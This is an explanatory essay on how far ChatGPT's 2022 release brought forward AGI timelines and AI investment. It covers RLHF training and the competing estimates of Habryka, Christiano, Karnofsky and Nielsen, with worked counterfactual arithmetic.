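# How much ChatGPT shifted AI timelines and investment

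## ChatGPT, RLHF and what a shift in timelines means

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It answers typed questions and requests in ordinary language, and it drew tens of millions of users within weeks. Researchers, investors and forecasters have since disagreed about how the release changed the field, and in particular about how much sooner it will bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for AGI, so each forecast or survey uses its own. A "timeline" is the date at which someone expects AGI or another stated level of AI to arrive, and timelines "shorten" when that date moves earlier.

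The dispute is partly about money and talent, and partly about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Several of the people who developed RLHF saw it as a step towards safer AI. If RLHF made ChatGPT a success, and that success hastened AGI, then safety research helped reduce the time available for further safety work.

### The release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview on the web. OpenAI (2022) said it wanted to collect users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. The company had built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, a line of large language models that followed GPT-3 of 2020. That model had finished its main training in early 2022, so most of the heavy computing was done months before the release. Developers could already use close relatives of ChatGPT through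 OpenAI's paid programming interface. ChatGPT was new in being tuned for conversation and open to anyone with a browser. Launch-day coverage was modest in tone, with VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* calling it an "early demo".

A pair of answers in the release post hints at the difference tuning made. OpenAI asked two models about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. The older model, InstructGPT, accepted the premise and described how excited he was. ChatGPT first said that Columbus died in 1506, then treated the visit as make-believe. OpenAI chose the example itself, and the same post warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense and that slightly rewording a question could turn a refusal into a correct answer.

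The usual figure for ChatGPT's early growth is an estimate by the investment bank UBS that the chatbot had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, two months after launch. Hu (2023) reported it for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. About 13 million different people visited on an average day that month, more than double the December level. TikTok took about nine months from its global launch to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years. ITIF, a Washington think tank, summarized the same estimates in *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) and added a figure of 57 million users for the end of December.

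UBS estimated users from web-traffic data supplied by the analytics firm Similarweb, without a count of accounts from OpenAI. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gave a figure of 123 million monthly users, apparently from the same UBS note. Because the two press accounts differ this much, 100 million is best read as a round number. The comparison with TikTok and Instagram would still hold with an error of that size.

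Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, widened the comparison from phone apps to household technologies in *After the ChatGPT Moment*. It started from a chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig of the share of US households using each technology over time. Electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of households, and the telephone took about six. Later inventions spread faster. A line fitted to the data gives roughly 40 years to reach 70% for a technology introduced in 1900 and 17 years for one introduced in 2000. Extended to 2022, the same kind of fit predicts about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. In just under two years, 10% of the US population was using ChatGPT weekly, and the share reached 30% about six months later.

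The comparison is rough in several ways, most of which Epoch AI acknowledges. It compares individuals with households. Epoch AI has no direct count of American users, so it multiplies ChatGPT's reported worldwide users by the American share of visits to the website. The older technologies are mostly notable consumer electronics, which people had to buy and install, while ChatGPT was free and ran on devices they already owned. The starting date is also debatable, since language models existed before ChatGPT. Epoch AI answers that counting from GPT-3 would add only two years, and the technology would still have spread well ahead of the trend.

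ChatGPT's fast adoption is good evidence that people noticed it, but weaker evidence about money, because most users paid nothing. Epoch AI cites press reports of 20 million paying users out of 500 million in April 2025. We also can't infer a date for AGI from a user count alone.

### How OpenAI trained it

ChatGPT began as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Training runs the model over an enormous amount of writing and repeatedly adjusts it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, but it won't necessarily do what a user asks. Given a question, it may produce the answer, or it may produce four more questions, as though the page were an exam paper. In its catalogue entry for a later base model, *davinci-002*, OpenAI tells developers that such models "are not trained with instruction following"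 and steers most of them elsewhere.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a method that was already public. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had described the three-step procedure that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and OpenAI used the same procedure for ChatGPT, with slight changes in how it collected the data.

RLHF starts with example answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote good responses to prompts, some invented for the purpose and some taken from users of OpenAI's developer interface. The researchers then trained the base model to imitate those responses, using about 13,000 prompts, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. For ChatGPT, the trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

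In the second step people judge answers instead of writing them. The model produces several answers to one prompt and a contractor ranks them. From these rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the researchers fit a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the usual formulation, the gap between two answers' numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

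P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predicted chances match people's actual rankings as closely as possible.

The last step is reinforcement learning against the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization shifts the language model slightly towards answers that score higher. Nobody has to read the answers at this stage, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels. The researchers can then collect new rankings of the improved model's answers, fit a new reward model and repeat the process, as OpenAI did several times for ChatGPT. The language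 model learns the judges' biases as well as their good judgment. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

Strictly, RLHF is the second and third steps, but people often use the name for the whole procedure, which makes it harder to tell what RLHF itself achieved. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but that result reflects the combined effect of training on example answers and reinforcement learning.

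### Three quantities that people confuse

"ChatGPT shortened timelines by two years" could mean that people now expect AGI two years sooner, or that AGI will arrive two years sooner than it otherwise would have. These two shifts can differ greatly in size, and people often use investment as a proxy for either.

A forecast shift is a change in the date that people predict, whatever caused it. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 before trying ChatGPT and in 2043 afterwards has shifted by seven years. The size of the shift depends on the level of AI in question. In the forum thread *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT*, one person replied that their date for AGI had hardly moved, but their date for "semi-transformational narrow AI" had come closer, and they expected homework and exams to disappear first. A forecast can also shift because the forecaster has learnt of something that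 was already true. The model behind ChatGPT had existed for most of 2022, so someone who first encountered it in December and revised their forecast was catching up with existing technology. The revision by itself did not make anything happen sooner.

Extra investment is the money and talent that went into AI because of ChatGPT and would otherwise have gone elsewhere or arrived later. It is smaller than the total that went in after the release, since spending on AI was already growing. Estimates should also separate money brought forward from money added. A company that spends a billion dollars on chips in 2023 instead of 2024 spends no more over the two years than it otherwise would have.

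Acceleration is the time by which an event makes AGI arrive earlier than it otherwise would have:

acceleration = (arrival date without the event) − (arrival date with the event)

A negative result means that the event delayed AGI. Even after AGI arrives, nobody can observe when it would have arrived without the event, so every estimate of acceleration depends on a model, even if only an informal one.

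The three are easy to confuse because each can cause the next. Investors revise their forecasts and put in more money, which buys research and computing power that bring the date closer. But the size of one change doesn't determine the size of the others. To use invented numbers, a seven-year shift in forecasts could go with a 10% rise in one year's investment and an acceleration of one month. Conversely, a forecaster who had expected a popular chatbot in late 2022 would have had no reason to revise anything when one appeared, however much faster the field then moved.

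### Three versions of "without ChatGPT"

The definition of acceleration is ambiguous because "without the event" can mean several things. Anyone estimating acceleration has to specify the counterfactual, or what would have happened instead.

In the mildest version of the counterfactual, OpenAI delays ChatGPT by some months. Its research continues, GPT-4 still appears in March 2023, and the public meets a capable chatbot a little later than it did. Only the timing of the release changes, so ChatGPT's effect depends on how much the lost months of attention mattered.

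In a stronger version of the counterfactual, OpenAI never releases a chatbot to the public, and the first popular one comes from another company. ChatGPT's effect then depends almost entirely on replaceability, meaning how likely it is that someone else would soon have done the same thing. The effect is small if rivals were a few months behind, but larger if they were afraid to release what they had.

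The third version goes back further, to when researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games and then on language models. Suppose they had worked on something else. ChatGPT might still have appeared, either with supervised fine-tuning alone or with a form of RLHF that commercial engineers developed once they needed it. This version measures the effect of that line of research, and includes ChatGPT's effect only to the extent that ChatGPT depended on the research.

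A small example with made-up numbers shows how one set of facts yields different answers. We assume that the first popular chatbot sets off a rush of investment, whoever makes it, and that AGI arrives three days sooner for each month sooner the rush starts. We also assume that a rival would have had such a chatbot ready nine months after ChatGPT, and that without RLHF, OpenAI would have launched a supervised version a month after ChatGPT's actual launch.

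| Counterfactual | Delay to the rush | Acceleration owed to the event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT four months later | 4 months | 12 days |
| No ChatGPT; the rival comes first | 9 months | 27 days |
| No early RLHF research; OpenAI launches a supervised chatbot | 1 month | 3 days |

Two people could accept every assumption here and still quote figures that differ by a factor of nine, because one is thinking of the product and the other of the research. The order of the rows could also change. If a chatbot without RLHF had been too erratic to release, the rival would have been stuck too, because it would also have lacked the method. If developing RLHF from scratch had then taken everyone a year, the last row would be 12 months and 36 days, and early RLHF research would have mattered more than ChatGPT. The rows also shouldn't be added together, because part of whatever RLHF contributed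 came through ChatGPT and would be counted twice.

Published estimates of the acceleration range from a few days to several months. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, guessed a few days for his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, while the estimate of several months is for ChatGPT. Others hold that progress slowed. Google engineer François Chollet said in June 2024 that OpenAI had set AGI back by 5 to 10 years, according to Benzinga's *Google Engineer Says Sam Altman-Led OpenAI Set Back AI Research Progress*.

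## The case that ChatGPT brought AGI months closer

An early estimate in months came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a web forum where many people worried about AI risk discuss it. Christiano posted his defence of RLHF research there on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, and Habryka disputed it in the comments. He thought ChatGPT would bring AGI 8 to 16 weeks sooner on average, weighting each possible outcome by its likelihood.

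### Habryka's estimate

Habryka began by proposing to treat ChatGPT as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, on top of whatever GPT-3 had already attracted. He argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had raised OpenAI's valuation. He expected most of the extra investment to come from Google redirecting its own resources and from investors backing the wider AI industry, not from money going to OpenAI itself.

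Christiano thought $10 billion was unreasonable and asked how much was invested in AI in 2023 and how much that amount could plausibly vary. Most of the inputs below come from Habryka's answers.

| Quantity | Habryka's figure | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | $10 billion | Guess, made before the others |
| All AI investment in 2023 | $200–500 billion | Guess |
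| Variation between years | 50% of the total | Guess |
| Part of that variation due to products | 50% | Guess |
| Product-dependent variation | $50–125 billion | Calculated: total × 50% × 50% |
| ChatGPT's share of that variation | 8–20% | Calculated: $10 billion ÷ $50–125 billion |
| Effect per dollar, relative to other AI money | 3–5 times | Guess |
| Acceleration | 8–16 weeks | Guess informed by the other figures |
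| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | At least 50% | Guess |

Habryka used the calculated rows to check whether $10 billion was plausible, not to derive it. For that figure to be right, ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of the product-dependent variation, which he judged about right for what he considered by far the biggest AI product of the last few years. Even 40%, which on his figures would be $20–50 billion, would not have seemed crazy to him. He reasoned that the effects of products tend to be heavy-tailed, with a few successes accounting for much of the total, so estimates of the biggest success's effect are liable to be too low.

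There is a mathematical slip in this test, and correcting it helps him. When many independent causes push investment up or down, their effects do not add up to the overall variation. The squares of their effects do. Suppose investment has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the average) of $100 billion. A hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because

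√(100 × 10²) = 100

Christiano pointed out in Habryka's defence that a single cause could explain only 1% of the variance and still be worth $10 billion. Habryka agreed that he had been thinking about the maths slightly wrongly. So ChatGPT could have added $10 billion without explaining most of the year's variance, though this doesn't establish whether it did.

Another commenter thought the investment totals were inflated. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, and each paid salaries of $300,000 and spent two dollars on capital for every dollar of pay, each would employ about 55,000 people on AI, out of a total headcount of only around 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest nearer $50 billion between them, or $150 billion with Habryka's $100 billion for startups and new organizations. ChatGPT would then have to account for 27%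 of the product-dependent variation, which is harder to defend. But Habryka's $10 billion, if correct, would also matter more, because it would be almost 7% of all AI investment instead of 2–5%.

### From dollars to weeks

Christiano was willing to accept a 2–5% rise in AI investment once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting it, and guessed that the rise would bring AGI one to two weeks closer. Habryka thought the effect was several times larger, mainly because he expected a good part of the money to be aimed much more directly at AGI than most AI investment is. He therefore gave it a multiplier of 3–5, based on his earlier guess that a dollar spent on AGI research hastens AGI ten times as much as a dollar spent on AI applications.

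Suppose that 5% of ordinary AI investment goes to AGI research and the rest goes to applications. With Habryka's ten-to-one ratio, that multiplier would be 3 if about 37% of the money ChatGPT attracted went to AGI research, and 5 if about 69% did. Habryka gave no such breakdown, and called his uncertainty about the ratio huge. Brian Merchant, in an account for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, writes that Google and Facebook hastily began developing products in response to ChatGPT. Microsoft, which provided OpenAI with $10 billion in funds and cloud computing, got a ChatGPT-powered assistant called Copilot in return. This supports Habryka's claim of a race, but it is weaker support for a high multiplier because many of these efforts were applications. However, companies can use the same models and chips for both applications and AGI research.

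Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by 3–5 gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka raised this to 8–16 weeks for two reasons he didn't quantify. He thought the initial investment would probably attract more investment, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. A 5% chance that ChatGPT brought AGI two years closer, for example, would alone add about five weeks to the expected effect. Someone could therefore accept 8–16 weeks as the expected effect and still think the most likely effect was much smaller.

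Habryka also worried about which companies would be racing to build AGI. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and thought AI would be harder to regulate if both companies were increasing their commitment to it. These concerns would remain even if the date of AGI hardly changed.

When Reuters reported the UBS estimate of 100 million monthly users, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% in the same comment thread. He had thought growth that radical was possible but had not expected it. The increase would bring the original $10 billion to $15 billion, though he did not give a revised number of weeks. The news was a good reason to revise upwards, because investors could see the same growth, but the size of the revision was a judgment.

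### The part he credited to RLHF

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least 4–8 weeks by his original estimate. Christiano had estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought AGI a few days closer. The estimates differ partly because Habryka started with a larger figure for ChatGPT's total impact, but he and Christiano also disagreed about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF and whether someone else would have supplied it.

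Habryka argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he thought nobody else was close to doing the same thing. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built its own RLHF pipeline, and he did not count it as independent evidence because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He said a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without anyone else taking the step. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which would strengthen his point if the underlying models had stayed the same. However, as Christiano replied, GPT-3.5 was significantly more capable than GPT-3.

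Habryka's case is stronger because he made the argument before ChatGPT existed. By his account, he had spent two years telling people that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. Others answered that if this were true, researchers who cared mainly about capabilities would already be working on it. ChatGPT's success seems to support his side, although he allowed that he might be misremembering some of the conversations. He later cited the troubled launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat as further evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product.

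### The argument from compounding

An estimate in months doesn't require counting dollars. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a "playbook" for reducing the risks from misaligned AI, which included a successful, careful AI laboratory among its proposals. A commenter objected that any such laboratory would speed up the race by competing at the frontier. Karnofsky replied that it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months early brings transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society) forward by the same number of months. The commenter answered that those months were, if anything, a lower bound, because an early product brings in investment, talent and demand for computing power sooner, and the resulting AI helps to speed up further AI research. The commenter also called ChatGPT a "massive game changer",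 not a typical product release.

Compounding alone cannot make the months a lower bound, as a simple model shows. Suppose that the field advances by one unit a month before the rush of investment and two units a month afterwards. If the rush starts six months early, the field advances by 12 units in those six months instead of 6. The 6 extra units would otherwise have taken three months at the faster pace, so AGI arrives three months sooner. In general,

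acceleration = months early × (1 − slow pace ÷ fast pace)

The acceleration equals the full six months only if the field would have made no progress while it waited for the rush. Even if progress feeds on itself, the acceleration can't exceed the number of months by which the product is early, provided that a later rush would have followed the same course from wherever the field had got to.

The commenter is right only if the early rush was bigger than the later one would have been, or faster from the same starting point. The commenter distrusted the argument that "others would have done it anyway", partly because one important company can draw in others by showing that competition is possible. If ChatGPT attracted companies that a later chatbot from Google would never have attracted, the acceleration could exceed ChatGPT's lead over that chatbot. But that depends on how many companies entered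 and how much they invested, and the commenter gave no figures for either.

In the same exchange, the commenter guessed that the existence of Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, had shortened timelines by 3–5 months, mostly because competition from it had led OpenAI to release both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. This is an estimate of Anthropic's effect, not ChatGPT's, because it assumes that OpenAI would have released ChatGPT even if Anthropic hadn't existed. The commenter described the number as vague and gave no calculation for it.

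### An estimate in years

A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a post that called for less vilification of OpenAI, gave a much larger figure. They guessed that without OpenAI, the world would have taken another 3–7 years to develop something like ChatGPT. They argued that few organizations could have tried scaling GPT-2 up into GPT-3 or investing in RLHF, as OpenAI did, and that even fewer would have. The commenter called the figure "eyeballing" and asked for better-informed estimates. The guess concerns a world without OpenAI, whereas Habryka took GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as given and asked only what ChatGPT added.

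Delaying chatbots by several years would not necessarily delay AGI by as long. The commenter used two deliberately extreme models to show what the effect on AGI depends on. In the first, AGI arrives when computing power becomes cheap enough, whatever else happens, so OpenAI released GPT-3 and ChatGPT early without changing the date of AGI. In the second, computing power is irrelevant and AGI depends on a series of discoveries that researchers make roughly in order. Making one of them several years early then brings AGI closer, and each success also draws more people into looking for the next.

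The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second model, and so blamed OpenAI for bringing AGI 3–7 years closer. Even if a lack of discoveries is what limits progress, that is close to the most the argument can support. It assumes that the later discoveries could not have been made before the earlier ones. If researchers could have worked on some of them during the years without a good chatbot, AGI would have been delayed by less. Cheaper computing would also have let whoever built the first good chatbot scale it up more quickly.

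### Alignment work as a cause of acceleration

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, makes a broader argument in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023). He compares practical alignment work, including RLHF and the methods that followed it, to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so the controls that make a bomb safer to own also make it worth building. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, Nielsen writes, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions. His concern is artificial superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

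Nielsen applied this to ChatGPT more directly in a June 2025 postscript to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025). Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to accept. This was crucial to its launch, and its success then helped start a race towards superintelligence, backed by enormous sums of money and many talented people. He expects the pattern to repeat, because each improvement in alignment makes a more capable system acceptable to sell. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) calls such work "market-supplied safety", which companies pay for because it also gives customers what they want. It also describes Christiano's defence of RLHF as "thoughtful but unconvincing".

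He puts no number on the acceleration, so we can't use his argument to choose between days and months. He does explain how safety research could hasten AI even when the researchers have no interest in commercial success. But the comparison with Tay probably makes the effect look larger than it was. Without RLHF, OpenAI could still have trained a chatbot in 2022 on good example conversations, as it already did in the first step of making ChatGPT, rather than release an untuned one that learned from Twitter users.

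Nielsen's account of the market also weakens the case against the people who developed RLHF early. He says that Tay's public failure helped give OpenAI and Anthropic an incentive to develop methods such as RLHF. If the commercial incentive to make chatbots behave was that strong, companies would probably have funded the work eventually, even if safety researchers hadn't started it. In that case, alignment methods could have sped up AI a great deal, but the early researchers would be responsible only for how much sooner those methods arrived because of them.

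## The case that the shift was days or weeks

Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought advanced AI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Karnofsky gave no figure, but he argued that releasing a product a few months early can't bring advanced AI closer by more than those few months. Christiano and Karnofsky both relied on the fact that OpenAI was about to release GPT-4 anyway.

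### Four estimates for four different things

Christiano has given several figures, and they are easy to mix up because they concern different events.

| Event | How much closer it brought AGI |
|---|---|
| His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| A 2–5% rise in total AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| The same rise, lasting a single year | Under a week |
| OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |

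The estimate of a few days is for Christiano's research alone. He "wildly" guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, though not among the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. These figures are consistent. A 0.3% speedup over four years is a little over four days, and if each of the hundred people had contributed 0.3%, together they would account for 30% of all progress, leaving 70% for everyone else.

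He expects safety research in general to speed up AI progress only a little. Safety researchers are a small part of the field, most of them aren't trying to speed it up, and extra people add less when many are already working on the same problems. He allows that particular cases can be exceptions.

Christiano gave the two investment figures in response to Habryka's claim that ChatGPT was worth an extra $10 billion. He gave no calculation for them, but a rough one is possible. If progress rose in proportion to money, 2–5% more investment for one year would yield an extra 7–18 days of progress. Progress normally rises less than proportionally, because companies use the new money to compete for the same researchers and chips. The effect would stay under a week even at 5% if each 1% of extra money produced less than about 0.4% of extra progress, which is plausible.

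For a lasting rise, we can ask how long investment would have taken to grow by 2–5% on its own:

time ahead of schedule = ln(1 + rise) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

If investment doubles every year, a 2–5% rise puts it about 1.5 to 4 weeks ahead of schedule. If it grows by 25% a year, the same rise puts it 5 to 11 weeks ahead. AGI would move by less, because more spending doesn't speed up everything AI research needs. Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks therefore fits if investment is doubling roughly every year, but looks low if it is growing slowly. He said his answer depended partly on the existing growth rate.

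His figure for ChatGPT itself is higher because he thought the release had sped up AI in ways besides attracting money. He suspected that new people entering the field mattered more than the change in the date. He also said he hadn't thought about the estimate much. Habryka did not consider 8–16 weeks enormously far from it.

### A gap that was going to close

Christiano argued that ChatGPT made such an impression because people had badly underestimated language models. They had missed the progress since GPT-3, and many had never realized how good GPT-3 was. When OpenAI released a conversational assistant that anyone could try, a very large number of people discovered at the same time how capable the models were. He thought the gap between what models could do and what people believed would have closed anyway, probably by the time GPT-4 came out.

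On this account, ChatGPT's effect was that people found out about 15 weeks earlier, at the end of November 2022 instead of mid-March 2023. Christiano thought it reasonable to call the release a "really destructive decision", but not to treat it as the cause of $10 billion of investment that would otherwise never have happened.

Christiano proposed instead counting how many dollars of investment ChatGPT moved forward in time, and how far. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush of investment, and the rush was worth an extra $35 billion a year, then starting it 15 weeks sooner would add about $10 billion to the total invested by any later date. Habryka's $10 billion is therefore compatible with Christiano's way of counting if the rush was big enough. But if investors merely spent a fixed sum sooner, the eventual total would not change.

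Christiano and Habryka also disagree about how technologies develop. Christiano thinks "fundamentals" matter more than single events, and he finds Habryka's way of assigning causes implausible for other technologies too. In January 2023 he pointed out that language-model startups were raising money at billion-dollar valuations and that applications of the models were making hundreds of millions of dollars. Little of that revenue can have come from ChatGPT, which was free and eight weeks old. He also cited Microsoft's willingness to invest in OpenAI, decisions by Google's leadership, and the surprising effectiveness of transformers, the neural-network design behind these models, as other factors. If each had as large an effect as Habryka gave ChatGPT, he argued, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment, although dividing credit among joint causes is itself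 difficult.

An inevitable event can still do harm by happening sooner. When a commenter suggested that early work on RLHF must have been neutral if others would have done it anyway, Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that this is the main effect anything has in most of science and engineering. But he disputes the size of the effect. He thinks ChatGPT sped up the public's awakening to AI by a few months at most, and AGI by a few weeks.

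### Karnofsky's two models of investment

Karnofsky was replying to the commenter who thought that releasing a product some months early accelerates progress by at least that many months. He said to hold the date of GPT-4 fixed. In November 2022, OpenAI was deciding when to show people a technology it already had, and he saw no reason to assume that this decision changed when the next model would be ready. He had also read New York Times reporting that seemed to imply OpenAI had rushed out features it would otherwise have bundled with GPT-4.

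If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research would have continued. Karnofsky expected most of the progress in the months before GPT-4 to come from companies that were already active, and he thought they had enough money to work at close to full speed until then. New investors and recruits could have changed little by March. Their effect on later progress depends on what leads investors to invest, and he described two possibilities.

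In the first model, ChatGPT creates as much hype as possible, and after that only calendar time limits how quickly money and talent arrive, because raising funds and hiring staff take months. An earlier start therefore makes investment higher at every later date until the rush levels off.

In the second model, investment follows the AI capability that people can see. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, and could have earned just as much, without ChatGPT. Investment would have reached the same level once GPT-4 was out, so ChatGPT affected investment only in the months between the two releases.

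Some invented numbers illustrate how much the models differ. In the calendar-time model, suppose extra investment rises by $1 billion a month for two years, then stays at $24 billion a month. Starting three and a half months sooner eventually adds 24 × 3.5 = $84 billion. In the capability model, suppose a system as good as ChatGPT attracts an extra $2 billion a month. GPT-4 replaces it after three and a half months, so it adds only $7 billion.

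Karnofsky guessed the truth was somewhere between the two. Revenue matters a great deal to investors, and it seems to depend on both time and quality, because customers need months to adopt even an excellent product but will pay more for a better one. Image generators such as Midjourney were improving at the same time, and he thought they had also helped bring in investment. He also thought earlier attention from policymakers partly offset any acceleration.

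The capability model is hard to reconcile with what happened before ChatGPT. GPT-3 had been available to developers for more than two years, and better models had followed it, yet Christiano himself says people hadn't noticed. The word "visible" matters in this model because investors can't respond to a capability they haven't seen, and a free chatbot can show them one that already exists.

### The upper bound

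Karnofsky replied that nearly all the compounding effects the commenter had listed, such as extra investment and earlier recruitment, were going to begin at some point before transformative AI. If ChatGPT hadn't spurred investors, some other release or demonstration would have.

If ChatGPT made every one of these processes start three months sooner, transformative AI would also arrive three months sooner. Anything that keeps its original date, such as the release of GPT-4 or the opening of a chip factory already under construction, makes the acceleration smaller.

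As before, the bound fails if ChatGPT attracted companies that no later release would have attracted. Karnofsky also assumed there would be enough time before transformative AI for these things to matter either way. If timelines are very short, a late rush might not have time to produce results.

We can compare the estimates using the earlier formula, which combines how early the rush came with how much it raised the pace of progress. If the rush came 15 weeks early, it must have made the field 7–36% faster to produce Christiano's one to four weeks, and more than twice as fast to produce Habryka's lower figure of eight weeks. No increase in pace could produce Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks, because it exceeds the 15 weeks by which the rush came early. His average can be that high only if he gives real weight to cases in which GPT-4 would not have set off the same rush. He did allow for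 a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

### Whether GPT-4 would have done the same

GPT-4's release date is the safer assumption. Shortly before that release, the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* said OpenAI planned to announce the model within a few months. The post also mentions the Bing chatbot, which OpenAI helped Microsoft launch in February 2023. If Microsoft would have launched it then even without ChatGPT, the public would have met a capable chatbot before GPT-4, and the maximum acceleration would be less than 15 weeks. But Microsoft might have waited longer if ChatGPT hadn't already been a success.

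It is less certain that GPT-4 would have made the same impression. Christiano attributes ChatGPT's success more to its conversational form and easy access than to the quality of the model. If he is right, most people might have overlooked a GPT-4 offered only to developers, as they had GPT-3. But the reporting that Karnofsky cited suggests that OpenAI would have included some of ChatGPT's features with GPT-4.

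Christiano sounded less sure of the timing in October 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He said that if ChatGPT hadn't made a splash, there was a "reasonable chance" that GPT-4 would have, and if GPT-4 hadn't, a reasonable chance that a successor he called GPT-4.5 would have.

Even moderate doubt on this point changes the answer considerably. Suppose that there was a 70% chance of GPT-4 closing the gap after 15 weeks, and that otherwise it would have stayed open for another year. The average delay is then

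0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 67 ≈ 31 weeks

With the same 7–36% increase in pace, the acceleration becomes roughly two to eight weeks instead of one to four, and its upper end reaches the bottom of Habryka's range. The 70% figure is invented, but Christiano's low estimate clearly depends on the gap closing soon, not just eventually.

### Whether later spending counts against the estimates

Christiano and Habryka were both writing in early 2023, before most of the AI boom. Companies have since spent far more on AI, but that counts against Christiano's estimate that ChatGPT's effect was 2–5% of investment only to the extent that ChatGPT changed the amount or timing of the spending.

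Growth in spending also affects the estimate in two opposite directions. When investment is growing quickly, a given percentage rise puts the field ahead by fewer weeks, which favours Christiano's estimate. But if the awakening caused the growth, AI research could eventually move several times faster than before. A 15-week head start would then accelerate AI by 10 weeks if the rush tripled the pace of research, and by 13.5 weeks if it raised the pace tenfold. In that case, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks would be too low.

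Which of these effects dominates depends on which of Karnofsky's two models is right. If only calendar time limits how quickly money arrives, a larger boom makes ChatGPT's head start more valuable. If investment follows visible capability, GPT-4 and its successors would have brought much the same boom on much the same dates, however large it became. The total amount invested isn't enough to tell which model is right. Better evidence would be whether investment turned upwards soon after ChatGPT or only as better AI systems appeared. A bigger boom doesn't raise the upper bound under either model, because that bound depends on how long people would otherwise have gone on underestimating AI.

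### What they said later

Christiano gave the estimate of a few days in a footnote that he added long after the original post, because people, including Habryka and Nielsen, had interpreted it in different ways. He accepted that a few days is in some sense a big acceleration, and that it would be wrong to write it off. But he didn't think bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week was a major downside, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was done each week in 2018.

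On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Paul Christiano that ChatGPT must have drawn billions of dollars of extra investment into AI. Christiano didn't dispute this, and he gave no new estimate in weeks. He guessed that if AI development slowed by a year now, faster progress later would cancel half to two-thirds of the delay, because researchers would make the easy discoveries more quickly. The same reasoning would shrink the effect of a temporary speed-up, though he was talking about a slowdown, not ChatGPT. He also described his work on RLHF as "mostly a case of acceleration", since he had expected somebody to develop it at some point.

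Karnofsky had already changed his position by the time of his exchange with the commenter. In mid-2022 he had worried about this kind of acceleration when he considered whether a careful AI laboratory would do more good than harm. He worried less in 2023, because ChatGPT was already out and another early release seemed likely to add much less acceleration. This suggests he thought ChatGPT had already caused much of the acceleration that an early release could cause, which fits an acceleration of weeks or a few months better than one of days.

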